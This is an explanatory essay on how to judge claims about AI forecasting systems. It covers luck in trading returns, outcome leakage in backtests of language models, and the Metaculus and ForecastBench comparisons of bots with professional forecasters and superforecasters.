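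If the AI did make its money by forecasting, it may have needed only a small advantage. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a sceptical reply to the essay, argues that most events are so close to chance that even an excellent forecaster can do only slightly better than a simple rule. A small advantage can still produce an enormous profit. An AI that wins 55% of even-money bets and stakes a tenth of its money on each would typically multiply its money 57,000-fold in about 2,200 bets, or roughly 70 a week for seven months. An AI can also research far more markets than a person can, which Astral Codex Ten gives as one reason bots can make so much money without clearly being better forecasters than the best people.

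The founder doesn't expect to repeat the gain. He told the blog's author that his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi, and that people with similar AIs were now competing for the rest. So the result could be strong evidence that the AI had an advantage over those seven months but weak evidence that it will have one over the next seven. Preseen's results in open competition also vary with the period. Its bot came third in one season's forecasting tournament on Metaculus and stood around 40th partway through the next.

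Luck could much more easily explain the claimed 25% lead over the stock market. The portfolio was "market-neutral", meaning that it bet on some shares and against others so that moves in the whole market would largely cancel out. Suppose luck typically puts such a portfolio 15 percentage points above or below the market over the period. A portfolio run without skill would then finish at least 25 points ahead about one time in 20. If 20 firms each ran such a portfolio, the chance that at least one of them could make this claim would be over 60%.

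According to FutureSearch's *Forecasting Stock Revenue and Margins 5-10 Years Out*, its paper portfolio, which uses no real money, began on 5 August 2025. Schwarz says the company put its share rankings online that month, partly behind a paywall. If this is the portfolio in the essay, the company couldn't have picked a flattering start date afterwards, though it could still choose when to draw attention to the results. Schwarz says ten good months show that the method was good ten months ago, which matters less now that AI systems have changed so much. He also says the profits from the company's separate bets on prediction markets swing wildly because it has made so few bets.

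FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* gives a fuller record. As of 26 February 2026, the company's AI had forecast 153 Kalshi markets. The article lists all 24 in which the AI took a position, with its forecast, the market price and the amount of simulated money invested. The company also published its forecasts for the other markets, so anyone can check the losing bets as well as the winning ones and score the forecasts that led to no bet.

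A portfolio can also contain fewer independent bets than positions. Four of the 24 positions concerned the same Senate race in Texas, and all four favoured Jasmine Crockett over James Talarico for the Democratic nomination. These accounted for $15,654 of the roughly $50,000 invested, so one primary election could decide much of the portfolio's result. The AI disagreed most strongly with the market about how many rockets SpaceX would launch in February, but so few people were offering to trade that it could invest only $60. That forecast would barely affect profit, but it would count as much as any other in a Brier score over all 153 markets.

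For the $35 account, the equivalent record would include every deposit, every other account the founder had opened and every bet, with its date and the price he paid. A reader could then see whether the $2 million came from a few long shots or from thousands of bets with a small advantage, and whether that advantage had begun to shrink by the seventh month.

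## Was the comparison made before the outcomes were known?

A forecast in a vendor's report, unlike a bet on an exchange, can be made after the result is known. Management issued its forecasts for the eight quarters in advance because it needed them for planning. The vendor may have run its system on all eight quarters after they ended, as a backtest. In that case, only the vendor could have known the results when making its forecasts.

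### Formulas, people and language models

A formula is fairly easy to backtest because it uses only the figures someone gives it. The rule that repeats last year's growth, applied today to figures up to the end of 2022, gives the same forecast it would have given then. People are the hardest to backtest. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* points out that nobody backtests human traders, because they can't forget what happened and so can't tell what they would have done before the Brexit vote.

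Language models are more like the traders, because their training text includes reports of past outcomes. Nobody has a reliable way to remove what a trained model has learned about a chosen year.

Formulas can also benefit from hindsight. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) mention that the energy company Enron drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer hold the original figures. A formula tested on the restated earnings uses information that investors didn't have in 2000. But an analyst who finds the original accounts can rerun the formula on them.

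### How outcomes leak into a backtest

A language model's training data may include information from after its stated knowledge cutoff, the date on which the data supposedly end, so testing it only on later events may not be an adequate precaution. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it before asking that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, although the meeting was announced only on 8 November. The researchers can't be sure that the training data included later information, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the date.

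A model's stated cutoff may cover only the main stage of training, and developers may then train it on user preferences collected after that date. A company's instructions to its chatbot can also reveal later events. Anthropic's Claude reportedly had a cutoff of November 2024 and instructions that mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

Most AI forecasting systems also search the web. A tester can limit the search to pages from before a certain date, but websites often update a page and leave the old date on it. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation of atomic-bomb survivors, and restricted the results to January–September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

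Search results can reveal later events even when every date is right. A search for "jan 6" restricted to the years before 2020 returned an article about how the Electoral College works. The article was relevant only because the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 had led the search engine to associate the date with American elections. A system forecasting as if it were 2019 would get a hint that something was going to happen that day.

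The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a tester in 2025 wants questions from 2021 whose answers are now known, and includes one asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so the answer is "no". A forecaster who knew that the test was taking place in 2025 could work this out without knowing anything about her health, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could yet know that the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, had answers that a forecaster could deduce in a similar way.

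Some researchers use language models to write questions from old news articles, which causes a worse problem because a forecaster can guess some answers from the questions alone. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless a body had been found there. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from the same set and gave it no news. It answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, when guessing would have scored 50%. On questions from Metaculus, it scored 55%.

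News coverage distorts tests of company forecasts in the opposite direction, by leaving questions out. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so a question about its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 is unlikely to appear in a test set built from that year's news. The question would have been reasonable in 2024, and its answer is zero. A backtest that covers only surviving companies leaves out some of the largest errors a system could make.

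### Which of the eight quarters are safe?

Suppose the vendor ran its backtest in November 2026 on the eight quarters through September 2026. Its language model has a stated cutoff of December 2025, and the model's developer released it in May 2026. The customer is a listed company that publishes its results about a month after each quarter ends.

| Quarters | Results published | Could the training data include them? |
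|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | January to October 2025 | Yes |
| Last quarter of 2025 and first quarter of 2026 | January and April 2026 | Possibly |
| Second and third quarters of 2026 | July and October 2026 | No |

Paleka and colleagues treat the release date as the latest possible cutoff, as long as the developer doesn't change the model or its instructions afterwards. By that standard, only two quarters had results that the system could not have seen. If the system won both, a coin toss would have done as well one time in four. The vendor's "6 of 8" could also mean that the system lost both and won the six quarters whose results it might have seen.

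The system could not have learned the results of those two quarters in training, but if it could search the web in November 2026, it could have found the results of all eight quarters.

The model's training data may not include a private company's revenue, but it could still include news that management didn't have when it made its forecast, such as the start of a recession or the failure of a big competitor.

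### The 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting

In September 2024, Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. Their system used two GPT-4o prompts and a basic web search. They ran it on 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved and compared its forecasts with the crowd forecast, which combines the forecasts of the site's users.

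| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill score against the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| AI system before recalibration | 0.0999 | −0.05 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.0952 | 0 |
| AI system after recalibration | 0.0934 | +0.02 |

The system beat the crowd only after recalibration, a statistical adjustment to its probabilities. Phan and colleagues used a method called Platt scaling, which works on the logarithm of the odds:

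> New log odds = a + b × old log odds

The constants *a* and *b* are the values that best fit past forecasts to past outcomes. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.5, for example, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (odds of 8 to 1), and a forecast of 20% becomes 11%. This adjustment helps a forecaster who is usually too cautious.

FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, a critique from the same month, suggested that a fair test might apply the same adjustment to the crowd. FutureSearch disclosed an interest, since a simple system that forecast this well would make much of its own work obsolete. Its objection is still a good one, because anyone could recalibrate the crowd's forecasts just as easily. A lead that depends on adjusting only the AI's forecasts is therefore poor evidence that the AI forecasts better than people. Recalibration is a legitimate part of a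 forecasting product, though, if the developers fit it on other questions, and a buyer cares only about the final forecast.

The lead was also tiny. Added up over all the questions, it comes to about a third of a point:

> 177 × (0.0952 − 0.0934) = 0.32

A single leaked answer could account for the system's entire lead over the crowd. Suppose that without leakage the system would have given a 40% chance to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If an updated web page led it to give 98% instead, its score on that question would be 0.0004, an improvement larger than the whole lead.

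Phan and colleagues used a filter to discard articles containing information from after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues object that such a filter misses some articles and can give the system an advantage even when it works. Suppose an article published in May said that a merger was about to collapse, and an editor updated it in July to say that the merger had gone through. The filter would discard the article, so the system would not see the original report, which would have misled a real forecaster in May.

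Danny Halawi, who had led an earlier study of AI forecasting, reported that the system did not do as well on a different set of questions. He posted this informally, but it is what one would expect if leakage or luck had produced the lead. Backtests don't always favor the AI. In his own team's backtest, their system had a Brier score of 0.179, worse than the crowd's 0.149.

None of this proves that the 2024 result was wrong. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that the flaws they found inflated anyone's scores. FutureSearch withdrew one of its criticisms, about how Phan and colleagues had averaged the forecasts, after realising it had misread the paper.

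Live tests at the time suggested that AI was not yet superhuman at forecasting. In Metaculus's tournament for the third quarter of 2024, a team of the best bots scored 11.3 points per question below a team of professionals, a statistically significant gap. By the summer of 2026 the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points and was far from significant, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026, and in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The 2024 claim of superhuman skill was premature, but it looks much less far-fetched now than it did then.

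### Forecasting the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, sets its interest rate at eight scheduled meetings a year. Its decisions suit a backtest because they are public and unambiguous, but that also means language models have been trained on a lot of text about them.

George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* describes an AI simulation of the Fed committee that sets the interest rate. The researchers applied it to meetings as far back as 2000, and in 93% of cases it came within 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point) of the actual rate. A forecast of "no change" would have come as close roughly 90% of the time, because from 2000 to 2025 the Fed moved its rate by more than 25 basis points at only about one scheduled meeting in ten. Tara Sinclair, one of the creators, stresses that the model is a simulator and not a forecaster. It is meant to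 help people understand how the committee reaches decisions, and for that purpose it matters less that the model's training data may include the outcomes.

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* published a more careful test, which compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters, people identified as unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the newspaper backtested the system on Fed decisions from November 2024 onwards and controlled for what the model could have learned in training. The AI system was about as accurate as the market. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to stress the AI's weaknesses, but it quotes short passages from the newspaper's article that support its reading.

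The system seems to have matched the market largely by consulting it. In its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and before the September 2025 meeting it cited the betting exchange Polymarket and a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong. If the market price is used as the naive forecast, a system that only matches it has a skill score of about zero.

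Whether a system gets its accuracy from market prices matters to someone buying a revenue forecast. Traders bet large sums on the Fed's next decision, but there is usually no market in a company's revenue next quarter, so such a system would have no prices to use.

Good Judgment mentions controls on the model's knowledge but doesn't explain how the test kept later articles out of the model's searches. Seeing those articles would usually have helped the AI, so leakage probably doesn't explain why it failed to beat the market. The small number of decisions is a bigger problem, because the Fed held only 14 scheduled meetings from November 2024 to June 2026, too few to rule out a modest advantage for either side.

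Good Judgment's best example for its own forecasters is the September 2025 meeting. They put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI fell below 90% before catching up. The Fed did cut. With the market at 92% and the AI at 88%, the Brier scores would be:

> Superforecasters: (1 − 1)² = 0  
> Market: (0.92 − 1)² = 0.0064  
> AI system: (0.88 − 1)² = 0.0144

The differences are small, and a forecast of 100% would have scored 1 if the Fed had held its rate. A company that picks its own best meeting also chooses the period compared. The *Financial Times*'s earlier running comparison is better evidence. Good Judgment's *‘Superforecasters’ tend to beat the market* quotes the newspaper's journalist Joel Suss, who found that superforecasters had beaten the market on Fed decisions in 2023 and 2024 and were still doing so the following year.

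### Safer backtests

FutureSearch has tried to solve the search problem by saving the relevant part of the web before the outcome is known. For example, for a question about who would win New York's mayoral election in November 2025, its software would in June collect everything it could find about the candidate Zohran Mamdani. It typically saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages per question. After the election, the company can test a forecasting system that searches only those saved pages. The language model must also have a knowledge cutoff before the election.

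FutureSearch's first collection had about 150 questions and 1.5 million pages, and its second has 1,500 questions and about 15 million pages. Using these collections keeps out pages updated later and search rankings shaped by later events. It can't rule out that a model learned the outcomes in training, although FutureSearch says it has never seen this in its own tests. As a precaution, Paleka and colleagues would leave a gap of a few months after a model's stated training cutoff.

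The method also works only for recent events. The best language models usually have cutoffs within the past year, so a tester who wants to go back further has to use an older, weaker model. Paleka and colleagues note that the usable period is getting shorter because developers train on more recent data and replace their models sooner. If developers start updating models continuously, the usable period could disappear. FutureSearch likes a proposal by the AI researcher Owain Evans to train a model only on text from before 2020 and see whether it can predict events such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

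Testers can also measure how much information leaks. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system, puts the figure at 1.65% of search results. That may still affect many questions. If a system reads 30 results per question and the leaks are spread at random, about 39% of questions will have at least one:

> 1 − (1 − 0.0165)³⁰ = 39%

Many leaked pages won't reveal the answer, and leaks probably cluster on a few questions, so the harm may be much smaller. In the report's backtest, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, a lead small enough for a few leaked answers to matter. The developers also ran a live test against market prices in August 2025, but acknowledged that its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

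A leak-free backtest can still mislead if developers use it to choose between many versions of a system. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which a hidden coin toss affects every event in a period. If it lands heads, each event has a two-thirds chance of happening, and if it lands tails, a one-third chance. Suppose a developer backtests three versions on a period when the coin landed heads, using the log score, where lower is better:

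| What the version always forecasts | Average score in the backtest | Average score to expect in a new period |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 33% | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The developer would choose the first version, although the second is better for a period whose coin toss is still unknown. In real tests, an event such as the 2024 presidential election can act as the coin toss, because it affects hundreds of questions about the following year. Adding questions about the same year doesn't help. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with different forecast dates, so that no single event affects them all.

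### What live testing costs in time

A live test avoids leakage because nobody knows the answers yet, but it can take months or years. Metaculus published the results of its spring 2026 tournament on 2 September, in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), and its summer results on 1 December. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains that new models wait 50 days before they join the ForecastBench leaderboard because earlier rankings are too unstable.

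Company forecasts take longer to check. A comparison over eight quarters takes two years, and detecting the vendor's 2-point lead reliably would take 16 quarters, or four years. FutureSearch also sells forecasts of companies' revenue in 2030 and 2035, which nobody can check until then.

AI systems change a great deal in that time. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If that gap holds, a vendor that froze its system for a two-year test would finish with evidence about a system that ordinary chatbots had overtaken 18 months earlier. A vendor that kept upgrading its system would avoid this, but its results would come from several systems, and the early quarters would be weak evidence of the latest one's skill.

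Live records also let readers check claims that may have changed in retelling. FutureSearch reports that its paper portfolio returned 26.6% from August 2025 to May 2026, compared with 16.9% for the S&P 500. If the claim of a 25% lead over the stock market refers to this portfolio, the lead was actually about 10 percentage points, and the 25% may have been roughly the total return.

A record is worth starting now despite the long wait. A vendor can email each quarter's forecast to the customer before the quarter begins, at almost no cost, and note which version of the system produced it. A vendor that has served the same customer for two years could already have eight such emails to show a new buyer.

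## How have AI forecasters done against professionals on Metaculus?

Since the summer of 2024, Metaculus has run tournaments in which bots, working without human help, forecast events that haven't happened yet. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. Metaculus sets the questions and the dates of each season. It also sells the professionals' services, so it has some interest in how they do, but it has reported their shrinking lead over the bots in detail.

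The spring 2026 season ran from 7 January to 15 April. Metaculus released each week's questions one at a time, two hours apart, day and night, and gave the bots an hour and a half to answer each. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter. Metaculus drew about a third of the questions at random for the professionals, who had three days for each and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots couldn't see these forecasts or the discussion. They answered in the last hour and a half of the three days, which gave them slightly more recent news.

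Metaculus then formed two teams of ten and combined each team's forecasts. One team was all ten professionals, and the other was the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the professionals didn't answer. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

Metaculus chooses the bots on separate questions, so luck on the shared questions can't decide which ones make the team. Wilson and Bash, who analysed the early 2025 season, which introduced the current version of this rule, report that Metaculus chose this version before knowing the results.

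### The head-to-head score

For each question, Metaculus compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

> Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 80%.

> The event happens: 100 × ln(0.60 / 0.80) = −29  
> It doesn't happen: 100 × ln(0.40 / 0.20) = +69

The season's result is the average score over all the shared questions. An average of −20 means that when the professionals gave the actual outcome an 80% chance, the bots typically gave it about 65%. With an average of −1.25, the bots would have given it 79%.

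The score is logarithmic, so a confident mistake lowers it sharply. If the professionals give an event a 10% chance, the bots give it 1%, and it happens, the bots score −230 on that question. Over 99 questions, that one mistake would lower their average by 2.3 points, almost twice the professionals' lead in spring 2026.

### Six seasons

| Season | Bots entered | Bots' head-to-head score | 95% interval |
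|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 55 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | 44 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | 45 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 96 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | 173 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | 274 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is based on Wilson's reported p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of roughly 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. The summer gap was smaller, but Metaculus measured it less precisely.

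In the last quarter of 2024, the professionals' lead over the bots was not statistically significant. Two seasons later the lead was 20 points, and by the next comparison it had almost disappeared. A bot maker citing only the first result could have announced that AI had drawn level with the best human forecasters, and a reader who saw only the second might have concluded that AI was years from catching up.

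Four seasons of scores were not enough to show whether the bots were falling further behind the professionals. They seemed to be by mid-2025, but Metaculus declined to call this a trend, because a constant true score of about −15 would fit all four intervals.

Much of the apparent decline came from new types of question. The 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice ones in early 2025. Wilson and Bash report that the bots scored −37.5 on multiple-choice questions that season but −9.8 on yes-or-no questions, close to their −8.9 the season before.

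The professionals may also have improved. They had spent several seasons learning to work as a team, and those Metaculus asked thought this had helped them more than AI tools. A head-to-head score doesn't show whether the bots got worse or the professionals got better, but one of Metaculus' own bots provides a rough check. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout the first four seasons with only small changes, and fell from 4th of 55 to 82nd of 96. Late entrants and dropouts can distort such rankings, but the fall suggests that other bots were improving even as their gap with the professionals seemed to widen.

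The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to blame on luck. At 18.8 points, it is about four standard errors. The questions changed again, with multiple-choice ones falling from 18% to 9% of the total, but this explains little. If the mid-2025 bots had kept their score on each type of question and faced the spring mix of 63 yes-or-no, 27 numerical and 9 multiple-choice questions, their average would have been only slightly better:

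> (63 × −14.8 + 27 × −23.2 + 9 × −32.9) / 99 = −18.7

The series has no comparison with professionals for autumn 2025, so it can't show when in that period the bots caught up.

Better language models were probably part of the reason. Most of the bot makers who finished near the top in spring and answered Metaculus' survey were using GPT-5.4, which was released after the previous comparison. The software that makers build around the models also seems to have become more useful. Metaculus enters simple bots that search the news once and give a language model a standard prompt. The best of these came 2nd of 96 in mid-2025, but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

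### Close is not the same as tied

The spring and summer results don't prove that the two teams are equally good, because confirming a lead as small as 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions.

Showing that two forecasters are equivalent requires a different test, which is to choose the smallest gap that would matter and check whether the whole interval lies closer to zero than that. A gap of 5 points is the difference between giving the actual outcome 80% and giving it 76%. If that gap would matter, the spring result just passes, because its interval stops at −4.87, but the summer result fails. If a gap of 2 points would matter, both fail.

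The two seasons are more informative together. Assuming the true gap stayed the same, the precision-weighted average is −1.0, with an interval from about −4.1 to 2.1. This rules out a lead close to the 20 points of 2025, but either side could still have a small advantage.

The best bots now forecast about as well as top humans on questions of this kind. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions. These team results support "equal" but not yet "beat", because the bot team has never finished a season ahead.

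A company selling human forecasts could still use the same record to suggest the opposite. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that the professionals had won every comparison up to then, and they won again in the summer. The company could truthfully claim "six wins out of six", a result that luck alone would give a particular team only one time in 64. But that record comes mainly from the professionals' large leads in the early seasons, against bots that nobody would enter today.

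The result also applies only to the best bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which is about the same as giving the actual outcome a 71% chance when the professionals give it 80%. A company that buys an AI forecasting system without checking its record could easily get one of the weaker bots.

### Ranking the individuals

Metaculus also ranks the professionals and bots individually on the shared questions, by their total peer score for the season. A peer score measures how much better a forecast was than everyone else's on the same question. In both 2025 comparisons, all ten professionals finished above every bot. In spring 2026 they took nine of the top ten places, and in summer they took six, including the top four.

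The bots look much worse in these rankings than in the team scores, partly because combining forecasts cancels out some of the individual bots' errors. Metaculus found that the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team in spring, compared with −1.25 for the ten-bot team. A team loses this advantage if it includes many weak bots.

Each professional could also see the other nine's forecasts and read their comments before the question closed, while each bot worked alone. A professional with no view on Ethiopian elections could adopt a colleague's. The individual ranking therefore probably overstates how much one professional working alone would outperform a top bot.

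Ranking forecasters by total score favours those who answer every question. In spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average score of 23.2 would have put it fifth among the top 20, between two professionals. Metaculus uses totals because someone who answers only a few questions may have a high average by luck. The 95% interval for Chestnut's average ran from 11 to 35.

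Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous than ranking individuals, because the more individuals are ranked, the more likely it is that luck will put someone in the wrong place. In the spring, the top professional averaged 25.3 (interval 18.9 to 31.7) and the top bot averaged 20.5 (interval 14.4 to 26.5). These intervals overlapped, so the order was uncertain.

### The Metaculus Cup

The results that make headlines usually come from a different contest, the Metaculus Cup. Anyone can enter, and people and bots compete against each other on about 50 or 60 questions a season. In summer 2025 a bot from the forecasting start-up Mantic came eighth, becoming the first bot to reach the top ten. It came fourth that autumn. In spring 2026 a bot from Preseen, the company with the $35 trading account, came third behind two humans.

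Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers Are Beating Humans at Predicting Future Outcomes* (2025), a blog post quoting a press report on Mantic's eighth place, includes a warning from Ben Wilson, the Metaculus engineer who runs its comparisons of AI and humans. He pointed out that 60 questions is a small sample and that most of the contestants were amateurs. Many also barely took part:

| Cup | Best-known AI result | All entrants | Forecast over 75% of questions | Metaculus' own bot |
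|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Mantic, 8th | 551 | 51 | 37th |
| Autumn 2025 | Mantic, 4th | 539 | 42 | 23rd |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen, 3rd | 1,130 | 54 | 33rd |

In each season, everyone who finished above Metaculus' own bot belonged to the smaller group who forecast most of the questions. Mantic's "eighth of 551" was therefore also eighth among the 51 regular contestants. That is still a good result, but it puts Mantic in the top 16% of regular contestants instead of the top 2% of all entrants. Metaculus' bot came 37th in the summer, which is a respectable rank among all entrants but well below average for regular contestants.

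One high placing is also weaker evidence of skill when more bots compete. Suppose that 10 of the 54 regular contestants in spring 2026 were bots and that all 54 were equally good. The chance that a particular bot would finish in the top three is about 6%, but the chance that at least one of the ten would is 47%. Journalists could then write about whichever bot placed well.

A single question can change a contestant's rank considerably. In the Quarterly Cup of early 2025, a similar contest with 42 questions, one of Metaculus' bots came 25th of 617. According to Wilson and Bash, it would have come 34th without one question, which asked contestants to predict how the bots would rank. The bot forecast its own performance much better than the human crowd did.

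The Cup also rewards abilities that the comparison with professionals mostly doesn't measure. Forecasts earn points for as long as a question is open, so contestants gain by updating quickly, and a bot can check every question every day. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes how Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic-language Ethiopian government documents for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Few human contestants would do either for a $5,000 prize pool, though de Neufville works with Preseen and so has an interest in its reputation.

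Contestants can also use the crowd's forecast, which Metaculus reveals while a question is still open. According to Metaculus, this forecast has ranked in the top ten on the site's main leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. It would make a good naive forecast for the Cup, since anyone can copy it. There is no evidence that Mantic or Preseen copied it.

### Which placings lasted?

On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two humans with 621 and 588. Two more bots, cassi and Mantic's, were fourth and fifth. The *Hindustan Times* reported in September that an AI had won the Cup for the first time.

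The win is a milestone, but the margin in August was small. Laertes beat the leading human by 40 points, about what one question could produce if laertes had given the actual outcome 75% throughout and the human had given it 50%. Five places in the top ten are better evidence than one win because they don't depend on a single bot's luck, though they would be less impressive if half the regular contestants were bots. De Neufville compares such placings to exhibition results and doesn't think they prove that AI is equal to human forecasters, but he changed his mind about how close it is. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

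Mantic has the most consistent record. If it were only an average regular contestant, it would have had about a 1.5% chance of finishing in the top eight of 51 one season and the top four of 42 the next:

> 8/51 × 4/42 = 1.5%

Mantic attracts attention because it did well, so that figure has to be corrected for selection. With ten average bots, the chance that at least one would manage both placings is about 14%. But luck is a poor explanation for Mantic's whole record, because it was also the best outside entrant in Metaculus' bot tournament in early 2025, came fourth of 173 in the spring 2026 tournament, and was still fifth in the Cup that August.

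After its third place, Preseen's bot stood around 40th partway through the summer Cup. The company's two bots had come second and fifth in the spring bot tournament. Those results are stronger evidence of its skill than either of the other rankings, because the tournament had 297 scored questions, about five times as many as a Cup.

The bot tournament doesn't show which company is better, though. Preseen's bots averaged about 18.3 points per question and Mantic's 16.0, with widely overlapping intervals. Metaculus found that none of the top ten bots had clearly outperformed the others. GreeneiBot2 came first with an average of 18.9, and seven of the ten makers were hobbyists.

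## Have AI forecasters matched superforecasters on ForecastBench?

In Metaculus' tournaments, professionals and bots answer the same questions within days of each other. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, makes a less direct comparison. AI systems answer new questions every two weeks, but the superforecasters answered theirs once, in July 2024.

### How the benchmark works

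Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Software writes half of them from public databases, and forecasters answer each of these for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and each includes the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives examples from September 2025. One database question asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later, and one market question asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

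The human scores come from Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*. They gave 39 superforecasters nine days to answer 200 questions and used the median forecast for each. The superforecasters had the lowest, and therefore best, Brier score at 0.096, compared with 0.121 for 500 members of the public and 0.122 for the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The superforecasters' lead over the model was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

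Today's AI systems answer different questions, which may be easier or harder than those of 2024. The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty:

> Adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − question's difficulty

For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the market price was 70% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a Brier score of 0.04 and an adjusted score of 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. Lower is still better, and an adjusted score below zero means the forecast was more accurate than the market price.

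Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well everyone did on them, adjusting for each forecaster's accuracy on other questions. Suppose the superforecasters beat an old AI model by 0.03 in 2024, and a new system beats the same old model by 0.03 in 2026. The institute would rate the two as equal, although they never answered the same question. A real comparison may need several such intermediate comparisons, and each adds uncertainty.

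On market questions, market prices link the superforecasters' 2024 scores to the AI systems' more recent ones. This works only if prices were as hard to beat in 2024 as they are now. If AI traders have made prices more accurate since then, the comparison understates how good the AI systems are.

Since March 2026 the institute has reported results on a scale that Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

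> Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On the index, always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. When the index was introduced, the superforecasters scored about 71 overall and the best AI systems scored about 68.

### The July 2026 finding

Four months later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the start-up Cassi AI, whose software breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models.

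The superforecasters still ranked first in the table the institute posted with the announcement (reproduced by de Neufville). Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would put the superforecasters at least this far ahead 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

As with Metaculus' recent seasons, failing to find a significant gap doesn't prove there is none. A p-value of 0.14 is about the same as for the vendor's 6 wins in 8, and those wins aren't evidence that the system and management were equally accurate. The case for parity is much stronger for Cassi, whose score was very close to the superforecasters'.

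On market questions alone, Cassi ranked above the superforecasters, the first time a named AI system had done so. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often call for judgement about one-off events. Seventeen AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions in a preliminary leaderboard.

This was sooner than most people had expected. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in AI scores and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. By March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues had moved the estimate to May 2027. The 95% intervals for both estimates included July 2026. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median member of the public expected 2033.

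The institute cautioned that its human forecasts date from 2024, that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time, and that scores may shift as more questions resolve. It also noted that the intervals for many of the AI systems and the superforecasters overlap substantially, so the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### Good Judgment's objections

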